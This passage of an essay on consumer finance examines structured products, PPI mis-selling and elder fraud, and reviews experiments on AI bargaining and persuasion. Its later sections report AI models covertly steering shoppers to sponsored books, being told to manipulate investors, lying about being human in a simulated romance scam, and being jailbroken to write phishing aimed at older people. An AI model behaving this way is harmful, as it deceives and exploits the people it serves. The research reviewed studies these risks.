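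The effect of personalised prices depends on who can identify naive buyers. If every seller can, competition will lower the list price for those buyers to 70, and they will pay 100 in total instead of 115. But perhaps only a customer's present bank can tell, from years of records, that the customer never checks fees. A rival that offers everyone a low price will then attract careful customers too and lose money on them, so the present bank can keep charging its naive customers a high price. Laibson cites a 2018 study by Ru and Schoar of credit card offers sent by post in the United States, which found that less educated people received offers with lower introductory rates but much higher charges for paying late or exceeding the limit.

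Finally, people may buy things they have no use for. Competition brings a product's price close to the cost of making it, but that cost may be far more than the product is worth to the buyer. When every buyer is naive and the list price is 70, a buyer who values the product at 80 expects to gain 10 but ends up paying 100 and loses 20, even though no seller makes a profit. If the product is worthless to the buyer, they lose the whole 100.

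### Structured products in Europe

A *structured product* is an investment whose payout follows a formula tied to something else, such as a share index. *Catering to investors through product complexity* (Célérier and Vallée, 2016) examines 53,541 structured products that banks in sixteen European countries sold, mainly to households, between 2002 and 2010. These products raised about €1.45 trillion.

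One complex product, Jayanne 4, raised more than €2 billion for the French bank Crédit Agricole in 2007. It was linked to four share indices and credited the investor with 5% a year for the first three years. After that, it credited 5% only in years when none of the indices was below its starting level. After eight years, the investor would get their money back plus the greater of the total credits and the average growth of the four indices, measured every six months and capped at 100%. It eventually paid 1.8% a year.

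To measure complexity on this scale, Célérier and Vallée used a program to count each formula's features, such as a cap or a condition that triggers losses, from a standard description. They also recorded the *headline rate*, the annual return in the best case, which banks often put in the product's name. Among products that paid a fixed coupon, the headline rate averaged 8.2%, when ordinary five-year interest rates averaged 3.7%. Products in the sample with a known final payout returned about 2% a year.

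For 141 products linked to the same European index, researchers estimated the bank's cost of providing the payout and compared it with the price. The hidden markup averaged 0.76% a year. With disclosed fees, the total was 1.4% a year, or about 7% over five years. If an owner earned 5% a year before these costs and moved their savings from one such product to the next, they would have 5.7 times their starting wealth after fifty years instead of 11.5 times. Part of that cost pays for real work, so not all of it is a loss to the owner.

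Each additional feature was associated with a headline rate 0.29 percentage points higher, an annual bank markup 0.34 points higher, and an annual investor return 0.40 points lower. When interest rates fell by one percentage point, headline rates fell by only about a third of a point, and banks sold more products that could lose investors all their money. Célérier and Vallée conclude that banks used complexity to attract savers who wanted higher returns than were safely available.

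These are correlations, and the markups come from products issued in only two months, July 2009 and October 2010. Complex products might also suit some investors' needs, though that would not easily explain why they were more profitable for banks. Célérier and Vallée also report that savings banks, which mainly serve rural and lower- to middle-income households, sold more complex products than commercial banks did. But private banks, which serve wealthy clients, sold products with nearly as many features as those of savings banks. Wealthy people may have wanted the complexity, or may have been no better than others at understanding it.

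Although more than 400 firms distributed these products, the average number of features rose by over 15% in eight years. This is consistent with Laibson's model, in which many sellers can keep profiting from the same confusion, and hard to reconcile with the idea that competition makes products simpler.

### Two bonds, one obviously worse

Buyers can go wrong with much simpler choices. Egan (2014), in *Brokers vs. Retail Investors*, studied *reverse convertibles*, bonds that pay a high fixed rate but may repay the investor in shares if the price of those shares falls too far. On 30 June 2008, JPMorgan Chase issued two one-year bonds of this kind linked to Microsoft's shares. They cost the same, and if Microsoft's shares ever closed below $22.68, both would repay investors with the same number of shares. One paid 11.25% interest and the other 9%, but customers bought more than ten times as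 much of the 9% bond.

JPMorgan paid brokers a 3.09% commission for selling the 9% bond and 2.15% for selling the better one. Egan found over a hundred bonds in such pairs in American data for 2008 to 2012. Buyers of the worse bond gave up 1.6 percentage points of risk-adjusted return on average, yet customers as a whole bought 16% more of the worse bonds than of the better ones. In the published version, *Brokers versus Retail Investors*, Egan (2019) reports that brokers typically earned twice as much for selling the worse bond. British lenders also paid commissions to car dealers who arranged loans for car buyers.

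The buyers could easily have seen that 11.25% was better than 9%, but they probably didn't know that the better bond existed, and they relied on a broker who had a reason not to mention it. Egan estimated from a model of the market that giving brokers the same interests as their clients would raise clients' returns by 0.8 percentage points. Clients would still have to search, which cost an average of $207 in time and delay on a $10,000 investment. An AI adviser could find the better bond at once and almost for free, provided nobody paid for it to recommend the other one.

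### Payment protection insurance

Britain's largest mis-selling scandal involved an ordinary product, *payment protection insurance* (PPI), which covers a borrower's repayments if they fall ill, have an accident or lose their job. British borrowers held more than 12 million policies, and nearly all had bought them while arranging the loan or credit card. According to the Competition Commission's *PPI* (2009), many did not know they could buy it elsewhere, and few compared prices. Rival insurers could hardly reach them before they signed.

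The lack of competition showed in both payouts and profits. The Independent reported that the Office of Fair Trading had found PPI insurers paid out only 15% to 20% of premiums in claims each year, against 55% for home insurance. Retail Banker International quoted the Commission's estimate that the twelve largest sellers made £1.4 billion more than their cost of capital in 2006, on premiums of £3.5 billion.

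Some of this money went back to borrowers. The Competition Commission's *Payment protection insurance market investigation* (2010) accepted that profits on PPI held down the price of credit, which it called the "waterbed effect". People who took a loan but refused the insurance were therefore like Gabaix and Laibson's careful buyers, because the borrowers who bought PPI helped pay for their cheaper loans.

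Lenders have since repaid £38.3 billion, counting payments between January 2011 and December 2019, according to *Monthly PPI refunds and compensation* from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). The FCA counted over 32.4 million complaints to firms. When the customer had held a policy, firms paid in more than 80% of cases, mostly because they had mis-sold it.

Many customers complained only after much prompting. The FCA set a complaints deadline of August 2019 and advertised it for two years. Firms received 3.7 million complaints in the first ten months of the campaign and 8.9 million in the remaining fourteen. A court can refuse to enforce a grossly unfair bargain, but few borrowers would have sued over a premium of about £30 a month, even if they had noticed it. Some customers paid claims management companies to recover the money. Citizens Advice's *The cost of redress*, written when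 firms had set aside about £22 billion, estimated that consumers could have paid these companies up to £5 billion.

PPI shows that a legal system can compensate people for losses on a very large scale, years later. However, the authorities could see what had gone wrong by comparing premiums with claims and asking how staff had sold the policies. They might find it harder to recognise an unsuitable product if an AI had designed it for one customer and persuaded them that it was what they needed.

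### Telling buyers more

Disclosure is the mildest remedy, and it helps most when the charge is a single number in a prominent place. Laibson reports an experiment by Brown, Hossain and Morgan with 76 online auctions of iPods. If bidders took the shipping fee fully into account, they would lower their bids by the same amount, and raising the fee would not increase the seller's revenue. When the fee appeared only at checkout, an extra dollar of shipping raised revenue by $1.13. When it appeared at the top of the page, revenue still rose by $0.66, about two-fifths less.

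Financial disclosures are often long. Freund (2023) argues in *Investors Take Note* that digital sales platforms and custom-made indices have made American structured notes more complex, which makes the crucial points harder and more expensive for issuers to explain, and harder for investors and regulators to understand. The brokers' commissions in Egan's study were public too, because American regulators required issuers to disclose them.

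Firms can also move a charge to where disclosure rules do not apply. From 2007, the European directive MiFID made sellers disclose their commercial and management fees. Célérier and Vallée suspect that this gave banks more reason to hide their profit inside the payout formula.

Most of this evidence concerns human readers. An AI adviser can read all of a long document, so disclosure might protect its client far better than it has protected people so far. Regulators would then need to worry less about a document's length and more about whether it is complete and who pays the adviser.

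### Restricting who can buy

Suitability rules require a seller to check that a product is right for the customer. The EU directive MiFID introduced such tests for complex products, but most European structured products were exempt because they had the legal form of an ordinary investment fund, which the directive classed as "non-complex". A later directive, MiFID 2, corrected the classification.

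American rules relied more on wealth. Most structured products in the US were unregistered, and only investors with at least $1 million could buy those. Wealthy people can better afford a loss and may be able to pay for advice, but they don't necessarily understand a product's formula. In an economy where AIs do most of the work, many humans might have more than $1 million and still be badly outmatched by their counterparties, and a wealth test wouldn't protect them.

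### Banning the product or the sale

Bans don't depend on the buyer understanding the product. Norway stopped firms from selling structured products to ordinary investors in 2008. In 2010 France set a limit of three features for products that put the investor's capital at risk, and in 2011 Belgium asked firms to stop selling particularly complex products to individuals. The Belgian moratorium is voluntary, but most firms appear to follow it. The trade publication SRP reported that 84% of sales in early 2024 complied, although the share of products sold outside the moratorium's scope had almost doubled in three months, to 5.5%. These figures don't measure whether investors earned more as a result.

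In 2009 the Competition Commission decided to forbid lenders to sell payment protection insurance (PPI) until seven days after the loan, though customers could request it by phone after 24 hours. It also banned policies that charged the whole premium at the start, because their refund terms made switching expensive. Barclays appealed, and a tribunal sent the sales ban back for reconsideration because the Commission had not considered the inconvenience to customers.

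The Competition Commission therefore tried to measure how inconvenient the delay would be. Depending on the product, about 50% to 60% of customers would find it inconvenient, while 30% to 36% preferred a delay. For insurance on personal loans, buying on the spot rather than calling back a day later was worth £9 a month to customers, and the average premium was £30.50. The Commission expected the delay alone to cut the number of people buying this insurance by about a fifth. It concluded that lower prices would outweigh these drawbacks, and kept the ban.

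Meanwhile, most large sellers had been developing products to sell under the new rules, mostly short-term income insurance. A ban on one product gives firms a reason to design another that the ban doesn't cover. Human firms need months to do that, but an AI might need only minutes, so a list of forbidden products could quickly become useless. It would be safer to list the few simple products that sellers may offer to outmatched owners, though those owners would then miss any new product that was good for them.

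### Making the seller responsible for the outcome

Britain's Consumer Duty, which came into force in July 2023, is broader. It requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, including fair value and communications they can understand. In the worked case, a firm would have to consider the 115 that its naive customers actually paid, and could no longer defend itself by pointing to a list price of 85 and a charge in the small print. A PPI policy that returned less than a fifth of premiums in claims would also be hard to justify.

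The Duty is difficult to evaluate so soon. Customers made 1.4 million PPI complaints in August 2019 alone, a decade after the Competition Commission's first report, so a few years without a comparable scandal would be weak evidence of success. The FCA also has to judge what a product is worth before it can call the price unfair. That took little more than comparing premiums with claims for PPI, but the regulator would probably need an AI at least as capable as the seller's to judge a product that an AI had designed.

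## How AI systems persuade and bargain

The losses described so far came mostly from dealing with human firms. Since 2025, researchers have run experiments in which AI systems bargain over goods or try to change what people believe, buy and give away. The stakes were small, and the models were far less capable than the AIs that might one day run most of the economy. But the results give some idea of how much a more capable party gains and whether the people on the losing side notice.

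### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long classified-ads market held in December 2025 for 69 employees in its San Francisco office. The company's AI model, Claude, interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they liked to negotiate. Each person then got a Claude agent with $100 to spend. The agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone, and one bought an employee a snowboard identical to one he already owned. People later brought in the goods and exchanged them.

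Anthropic ran four copies of this market at once. In two of them, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller, weaker model. The only real market was one of the all-Opus ones, where agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Participants filled in a survey about all four markets before they learned which was real or how the markets differed.

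For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. Each gap was about an eighth of the mean price of $20.05, and the median price was $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. People represented by Opus also completed about two more deals each. Some of the price gap may come from Opus finding better trading partners rather than haggling better.

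The participants barely noticed the difference. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance. Perhaps a few dollars mattered less to them than which things they ended up with. Still, they could compare the two sets of results, which an ordinary owner can't do. Someone who sees only the worse result has even less reason to complain or look for a better agent.

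Tougher instructions didn't help much either. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from their higher asking prices, and buyers who asked for it didn't pay less.

The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues for small sums, and Anthropic had not tried to make the market adversarial. The experiment also compared two AI models, and the gap between an AI and a human could be larger or smaller. If a retiree who spends 4% of their wealth each year lost an eighth on both sales and purchases, they would lose about 1% of their wealth a year, bringing their total withdrawals to slightly more than a 5% return could cover. Today the loss would be much smaller, because most of their purchases have posted prices and shares trade at public prices, but AI agents might make individual bargaining common again.

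### Unequal agents in simulated markets

In *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), nine AI models bargained over simulated purchases of electronics, vehicles and real estate. Both sides were given the retail price. The buyer was also given its own budget, and the seller an estimate of the wholesale cost. The study compared one strong model, DeepSeek-R1, with three weaker ones. The weaker models paid about 1% to 2% more than DeepSeek-R1 did when buying from a strong seller, and received about 7% to 14% less than it did when selling to a strong buyer.

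On a $500,000 house, a weak agent would cost a buyer $5,000 to $10,000 and a seller $35,000 to $70,000. The seller's loss is worrying for people who live by selling what they own. However, these estimates come from averages over only 39 cases, and expensive real estate dominates the averages.

Some agents lost their clients' money largely through their own mistakes. One small model, Qwen2.5-7B, exceeded its client's budget in about 12% of cases. Other agents revealed a generous budget when the seller asked, and then agreed to pay more than the list price. Agents with larger budgets also tended to settle sooner, and the average discount was almost nine percentage points lower with the largest budgets than with the smallest. A wealthy owner might get a better price by not telling their agent how much they can afford.

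The weak models in that study are now very old, but newer models also differ in how well they bargain. In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 captured more of the possible gains from a deal than Grok 4.20, and both did far better than the older GPT-4o-mini. The models ranked the same when the other side made its offers without conversation.

Knowing more about the other side doesn't always lead to a better deal. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) told some AI agents what the other side valued. The agents understood this information but often made concessions without getting much in return, and the opening offers largely determined the final terms. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) likewise reports that biases in bargaining persisted as models improved. Owners might benefit from such weaknesses for now, but they would be unwise to rely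 on them lasting.

### People bargaining against AI

People have had mixed results when bargaining directly against an AI. In one scenario in *PieArena* (2026), with a sample of 68, people got 39.7% of the $200,000 that the two sides could gain by agreeing. In another, with a sample of 40, people averaged 28,388 points to the AI's 22,682, although the margins of error overlapped.

Even in the first scenario, people ended up about $79,000 better off on average than without a deal. An owner who always got 40% of the gains would keep getting richer, but their share of total wealth would probably fall. They would lose wealth outright only if they accepted deals that were worse than no deal, as buyers do in the oil puzzle.

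*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) reports that people and language models can get similar results while behaving differently. In its bargaining game, people made concessions out of a sense of fairness, while language models negotiated cautiously and accepted most offers. An AI that accepts most offers is an easy counterparty, but a firm that uses one to sell things has good reason to make it bargain harder.

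### Reasons, falsehoods and weaknesses

Bargaining sets the terms of a deal the owner already wants, while persuasion can change which deal they want. Some persuasion is good for the owner. For example, a client may move a lot of money after an adviser shows them that their fund charges too much, and end up richer.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "rational persuasion" for giving people relevant facts and sound reasons that they can examine for themselves. Manipulation gets around a person's ability to reason. It includes deception, which means deliberately causing a false belief, but a manipulator can also exploit a weakness such as fear, guilt or loneliness without saying anything false.

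The protections that might work depend on how the seller persuades. An owner, or an AI working for them, can check whether a statement about a product is false, but checking facts does little for someone who buys because they are lonely and the seller is kind to them. Sellers can also mislead people with true statements by leaving out whatever counts against the sale.

### Out-arguing experts

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with skilled, well-paid human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Across four experiments, 6,923 people took part in nearly 19,000 text conversations. In the first three experiments, a person or an AI argued for a position on a British policy question, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. The human persuaders included four world champion debaters, who helped choose the questions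 and could win up to £1,000.

| Persuader | Average rise in agreement, compared with a neutral chat |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after AI coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | about 13 points |

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and came almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the experiments, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds.

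Participants could hardly tell which claims were true. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, so the measured effect reflects both good reasons and false statements. An owner who hears dozens of claims in 15 minutes can't check them all, but can end the conversation and ask someone else to check them.

When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

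These results go beyond those in an earlier paper, *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), which combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and concluded that language models could match humans at persuasion, depending strongly on how people used the models.

### Persuasion with money at stake

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found no correlation between how much AI conversations changed people's attitudes and how much they changed behaviour, such as signing a petition. Giving people information was especially effective at changing attitudes, but not at changing behaviour. Experiments in which people give up something of value are therefore more relevant to owners than experiments that only measure attitudes.

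Hackenburg and colleagues, in their fourth experiment, let people donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation with an AI or a professional canvasser. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with a neutral chat, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

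This fading gives owners limited protection, because a gift or a signed contract can outlast the feeling that led to it. It suggests that a waiting period could help, like the seven days British lenders had to wait before selling payment protection insurance. But the follow-ups came months later, so they don't show how much of the effect would wear off in a week.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book using either a search engine or one of five leading AI models. They secretly marked a fifth of the books, chosen at random, as sponsored. The last column gives participants' average score for identifying the sponsored books, with anyone who noticed no bias scored as zero.

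| How the sponsored books appeared | Chose a sponsored book | Identification score |
|---|---|---|
| At the top of search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| First among the AI's suggestions, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| AI tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| AI tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| AI tried to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

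The instruction to persuade mattered, while the chat format alone made little difference. The fall from 61.2% to 55.5% with labels was small enough to be chance. The models rarely invented facts. They praised the sponsored books at length and matched them to the reader's tastes, but gave the other books short descriptions with caveats. Disparaging the alternatives was the tactic most strongly associated with success. Most of this was selective emphasis, which a check for false statements would miss.

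It is less clear that anyone lost out. Sponsorship was random, so the sponsored books should have been no worse on average. People the AI had steered were about as likely as others to keep their book rather than swap it for $1. But a real seller would promote whatever paid best, as the brokers in Egan's study did. The stakes were also low. In every group, more than 60% of people preferred the dollar, although books in the catalogue cost $7.40 on average. People may be much more careful when choosing a pension.

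In one part of the study by Akbulut and colleagues, people in Britain, the United States and India divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one. They then either talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had secret instructions to promote one of the funds, or read cards that favoured one. Among those who had first preferred the other fund, 62% to 65% moved most of the money to the promoted fund after talking to the AI, compared with 35% of those who read the cards.

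Participants could then keep a small bonus, $1 in the United States, or stake some of it on the mix of funds they had chosen. After reading the cards, 52% did so. The figure was 60% when the AI had instructions to promote a fund without deceiving anyone, and 62% when it also had instructions to use manipulative tactics. The last two figures did not differ significantly. Staking the bonus may have been sensible, since it could double, stay the same or halve.

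The researchers counted manipulative tactics only in separate conversations about public policy. Telling the AI to manipulate people raised the share of replies that used at least one tactic from 8.8% to 30.3%, but appeals to fear and guilt were associated with smaller changes in belief. The investment results therefore show that the AI influenced people's choices, but not whether it did so with good reasons or by exploiting weaknesses. The AI had much less influence in a similar task about health supplements, so generalising from one kind of decision to another would be risky.

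### False identities

Fraud depends more directly on falsehood. A *phishing* message pretends to come from a trustworthy sender to trick someone into revealing information or clicking a harmful link. Heiding and Lermen sent AI-written phishing emails to 108 older volunteers in California for *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025). Twelve (11%) clicked on a link.

Carrier Management (2025), which carried a Reuters investigation of the same test, reports that 5.8% of the test emails companies sent to their own employees succeeded. That rate is not comparable with the 11% figure, which is a share of people rather than emails. Measured by email, the success rate among the older volunteers was 4.5% (12 of 268).

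Reporters picked the nine most promising emails from several dozen for the test, which may have raised the number of clicks, but the volunteers knew they were in a study about emails and may have been unusually careful. The test had no human-written emails for comparison, so it can't show that AI made the messages more convincing. An earlier study led by Heiding found that AI-written phishing emails could work as well on university students as human-written ones. Clicking doesn't necessarily lead to a loss. One 85-year-old volunteer who clicked had nearly lost $200 in a real scam the previous Christmas, but his bank blocked the payment.

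Other frauds begin with weeks of friendly conversation. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025), 22 people chatted for a week with two partners they believed were human, though one was an AI. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of them and the human 18%. Participants also reported trusting the AI more, and one described it as "a very good listener". The AI lied about being human, but it seems to have won people's trust mainly by paying attention to them.

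The sample was small and came mostly from a university, the two partners recommended different apps, and nobody risked any money. The cost of running such a fraud may matter more than the difference in success. In one scam operation that Gressel and colleagues examined, 87% of the staff worked on contacting people and winning their trust. Because this takes so much work, scammers concentrate on people who seem likely to pay a lot. AI could make it cheap enough to befriend almost anyone with savings.

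### AI on the owner's side

AI can also help people recognise fraud. *Enhancing User Resilience Against AI-Augmented Phishing* (2026) describes EmailKnight, an assistant that detects phishing emails and offers training. In a test with several hundred phishing emails, it flagged them all. The test did not measure whether its users lost less money.

Heiding and Lermen trust technical proof of who sent a message more than detectors, because criminals can keep rewriting a message until it gets past a detector. Such proof works however convincing the message is. Friendly conversation is especially hard to screen. Gressel and colleagues gave three widely used moderation tools 250 simulated conversations from the early stages of romance scams, and none of the tools correctly identified any of them.

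The evidence on bargaining favours using a strong AI agent over a weak one. It doesn't show that an agent does better than the owner would have done alone, because nobody in Anthropic's market bargained for themselves. It is also unclear whether people can learn to match an AI by practising with one. Hackenburg and colleagues gave 43 elite debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have written in their place, and the debaters' persuasiveness did not improve significantly.

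An agent that talks on its owner's behalf also spares the owner the many claims that made AI so persuasive, provided that the agent is loyal. In the experiment by Salvi and colleagues, the same AI that helped shoppers search a catalogue of more than 5,000 books steered them towards the sponsored ones.

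## Financial abuse of older people

Real retirees provide a rough test of Hanson's comparison because many of them live in countries where courts enforce titles and contracts, and deal with people who think faster or know more about money than they do.

*Elder financial abuse* is the illegal or improper use of an older person's money or property. It includes fraud by strangers, such as a caller who pretends to work for the victim's bank. It also includes theft by people the owner trusts, such as a son who spends from his mother's account, a carer who takes jewellery, or a court-appointed guardian who steals from the estate. Older people also lose money through their own mistakes, such as putting their savings into one bad share. A mistake is not abuse, even though someone else often profits from it, but the two can be hard to tell apart. For example, if a confused investor buys an unsuitable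 annuity, the seller may have broken the law.

These losses call for different protections. A stranger has to persuade the owner to hand the money over, so a bank that delays a suspicious transfer can stop the fraud. A son with access to the account doesn't have to persuade anyone, and his payments may look like ordinary household spending. An owner's mistakes may not break any rule. The main American statistics come from complaints, so they mostly cover fraud by strangers. Parents may not want to report a child, and people can't report mistakes they haven't noticed.

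### What older Americans report

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, collects fraud complaints from the public and other organisations. *Protecting Older Consumers 2024–2025* (FTC, 2025) states that people aged 60 and over reported losing nearly $2.4 billion in 2024. *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress* (Rijo, 2026) covers the FTC's next annual report, which put reported losses for 2025 at just over $3 billion, five times the 2020 figure. Investment scams accounted for $1.06 billion of this, 42% more than in 2024.

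Older people don't seem especially easy to fool. In 2024, about 74% of their fraud reports mentioned no loss, and they were less likely than younger adults to report losing money, after allowing for population. They may be better at spotting fraud, or more willing to report a failed attempt. But those who did lose money lost more than younger adults, with a median loss of $900 for people over 60 and $1,650 for people over 80.

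According to Inland News Today's *Reported fraud losses among older Americans hit $3 billion in 2025* (2026), 6% of older victims lost at least $100,000 each, and their losses made up 70% of the total. These 6,769 people lost an average of about $310,000. In 2020, only 1,136 people reported losing at least $100,000. The number reporting losses under $10,000 grew far more slowly, by 39% between 2020 and 2024, so a general increase in complaints can't explain most of the rise in large losses.

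Many of these frauds exploit the victim's caution. A caller claims to work for a bank or a government agency, sometimes the FTC itself, and warns the victim to move their savings to keep them safe. Someone who has learned to refuse bets and bargains may still fall for this, because the caller offers neither.

Victims who notice quickly can sometimes recover the money. The FTC describes a person who wired $49,500 after a pop-up directed them to a fake Microsoft help desk. They reported it promptly, and the receiving bank froze the full amount after the FBI contacted it. Sometimes somebody else has to notice the fraud. Almost 16% of the 2024 reports about victims over 80 came from another person, such as a child or carer, and the median loss in those reports was $6,000.

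Refunds are small compared with losses. The FTC returned $311 million to consumers of all ages in the 2025 fiscal year, while consumers reported losing about $12.8 billion to fraud in 2024. British lenders repaid far more for payment protection insurance, partly because they were solvent firms that regulators could find. A swindler who collects cryptocurrency from abroad is much harder to pursue. AI companies that trade openly under their own names might be more like the lenders, so money may be easier to recover from them than it is in cases of elder fraud.

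In the FBI's separate count of internet crime, people over 60 reported losing more than $7.7 billion in 2025, according to Bîzgă's *Older adults lost billions to scammers last year, FBI warns* (2026). Global Market News' *Retirees Lost $7.7 Billion to Scams Last Year* (2026) reports that the number of complaints rose 37%, to more than 201,000. The 59% increase given in *The Scale of Elder Fraud in 2025* (2026) appears to refer to losses.

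Adding the FBI and FTC totals would double-count victims who complain to both agencies. The FTC's lower figure doesn't contradict the FBI's, because the FTC leaves most FBI complaints out of its totals for older people, as the two agencies record age in different bands. The FTC also misses older victims who choose not to give their age.

### Why the FTC's estimate is so wide

Most victims never complain to anyone official, so the FTC also estimates how much older people actually lost. Its estimate for 2024 was between $10.1 billion and $81.5 billion. The FTC divides reported losses by the estimated share of losses that victims report. Before dividing, it adds some FBI complaints and assumes that people who didn't give their age were as old, on average, as others who lost similar amounts. Both steps raise the reported losses used in the calculation well above $2.4 billion.

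The table reconstructs the calculation from the FTC's rounded inputs.

| Size of each loss | Reported by older people | Assumed share reported | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1,000 | $0.03 billion | 2% | $1.7 billion | $1.7 billion |
| $1,000 to $10,000 | $0.22 billion | 6.7% | $3.3 billion | $3.3 billion |
| $10,000 or more | $5.1 billion | 100% (low) or 6.7% (high) | $5.1 billion | $76 billion |
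| Total | $5.3 billion | | $10.1 billion | $81 billion |

The whole difference comes from losses of $10,000 or more. The 2% and 6.7% rates come from a study by Devesh Raval, who used the customer records of companies in nine FTC cases to check which victims had complained. The average victim lost less than $10,000 in every case, so nobody knows how often people report larger losses.

Neither extreme is very plausible. The low estimate assumes everyone who loses $10,000 or more reports it. The high estimate assumes that people who lose their life savings are no more likely to report it than people who lose $2,000. If victims reported a fifth of their large losses, the total would be about $30 billion. For 2025, the FTC's range is $13.3 billion to $119.5 billion.

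### Declining without noticing

Complaints provide little information about owners who lose money through poor decisions. Mazzonna and Peracchi (2024) studied these owners in *Are Older People Aware of Their Cognitive Decline?*, using data from the Health and Retirement Study, which interviews a representative sample of Americans over 50 every two years. Their sample has 16,270 people aged 50 to 80 who answered their household's financial questions at some point between 1998 and 2014.

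At each interview, people first said whether their memory had improved, worsened or stayed about the same since the previous one. They then heard ten words and recalled as many as they could, immediately and again a few minutes later, for a score out of 20. Mazzonna and Peracchi counted a fall in this score of 20% or more between interviews as a severe memory loss. The average score of people with such a loss fell from nearly 12 to about 8.

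Of these people, 77% said that their memory was the same or better. This probably overstates how many were unaware of a real decline, because the test is noisy. Someone who did unusually well last time, or was distracted this time, could score four words lower without any lasting change, and would be right to say their memory was the same. Noise also seems to partly explain why people who had just had a severe loss had about a 9% chance of another by the next interview, compared with 28% for everyone else. But the scores weren't only noise, since a severe loss also predicted decline in reasoning, calculation and other abilities.

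Mazzonna and Peracchi then compared changes in wealth, allowing for differences in age, education, employment, earlier wealth and other characteristics. Over the two years between interviews, people with an unnoticed memory loss did about $31,000 worse than similar people without a severe loss. People who had noticed their decline did about $5,000 worse, too little to distinguish from zero. The difference between the two groups was 6.8% of average wealth.

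The next table gives results, in 2014 dollars, for people with unnoticed memory loss. Financial wealth includes shares and savings but not homes or individual retirement accounts. The last column is the average for everyone in the category, whether or not their memory declined.

| Category | Kind of wealth | Extra loss over two years | Average wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Total | $31,000 | $379,000 |
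| Richest quarter | Total | $52,000 | $1,075,000 |
| Bought or sold shares in the past two years | Financial | $58,000 | $343,000 |
| Owned shares but did not trade | Financial | $10,000 (could be chance) | $167,000 |
| Owned no shares | Financial | $11,000 | $54,000 |

In dollars, the biggest losers were wealthy people who had been active in the stock market, and Mazzonna and Peracchi think bad investments are the main explanation. But stock trading can't explain all the losses. Among people without shares, the loss was about a fifth of that group's average financial wealth, a slightly larger proportion than among active traders, and the data contain eight times as many observations of people without shares. Some of the losses were in savings accounts and in things like jewellery, which people may have given away or lost to fraud.

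It also mattered who handled the money. When the person with the unnoticed memory loss did not manage the household's finances, the estimated financial loss was about $8,000, but this estimate is imprecise and the true loss could have been zero. The result suggests that a competent spouse can protect a household.

### Did the memory loss cause the financial loss?

Mazzonna and Peracchi also tested the reverse possibility, that losing money causes stress, which damages memory. They predicted how each household's wealth would change if its investments earned average market returns. These predictions tracked actual changes in wealth but did not predict who would suffer a severe memory loss. Wealth also fell after the first memory loss and showed no sign of falling before it.

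Unaware people do not seem to have been sensibly spending their savings. They reported better health than the people who had noticed a decline, and they did not expect to die sooner. Neither group increased its spending, medical costs or gifts to children after a memory loss. Unaware people also did worse than average market returns on the same mix of assets would have predicted.

The evidence is fairly persuasive, but it is observational. People reported their own wealth, and some may have forgotten assets, though Mazzonna and Peracchi found no sign that people unaware of their cognitive decline misreported more than those who were aware of it. The survey also records only the results of decisions, so we can't tell whether a loss came from a bad investment or a swindle.

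A model by Lusardi, Michaud and Mitchell, which Mazzonna and Peracchi describe, helps explain why awareness of cognitive decline would matter. Passive investors accept a basic return. Active investors put time and effort into earning more, which raises their return as long as their thinking is good. After a cognitive decline, the same effort lowers their return. Investors who recognise the decline stop trying to beat the basic return, while those who don't recognise it keep trying and end up worse off than passive investors. The same could happen to someone whose mind had not changed if the people or AIs they traded with became much more capable.

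Mazzonna and Peracchi excluded people over 80 and anyone too impaired to answer for themselves, so their results mostly concern mild and early decline. For more serious illness, they cite a 2021 study by Nicholas, Langa and Bynum, which linked dementia with bad financial outcomes both after diagnosis and well before it. Protection that begins only with a diagnosis would come too late for some families.

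### The leak rate among older people

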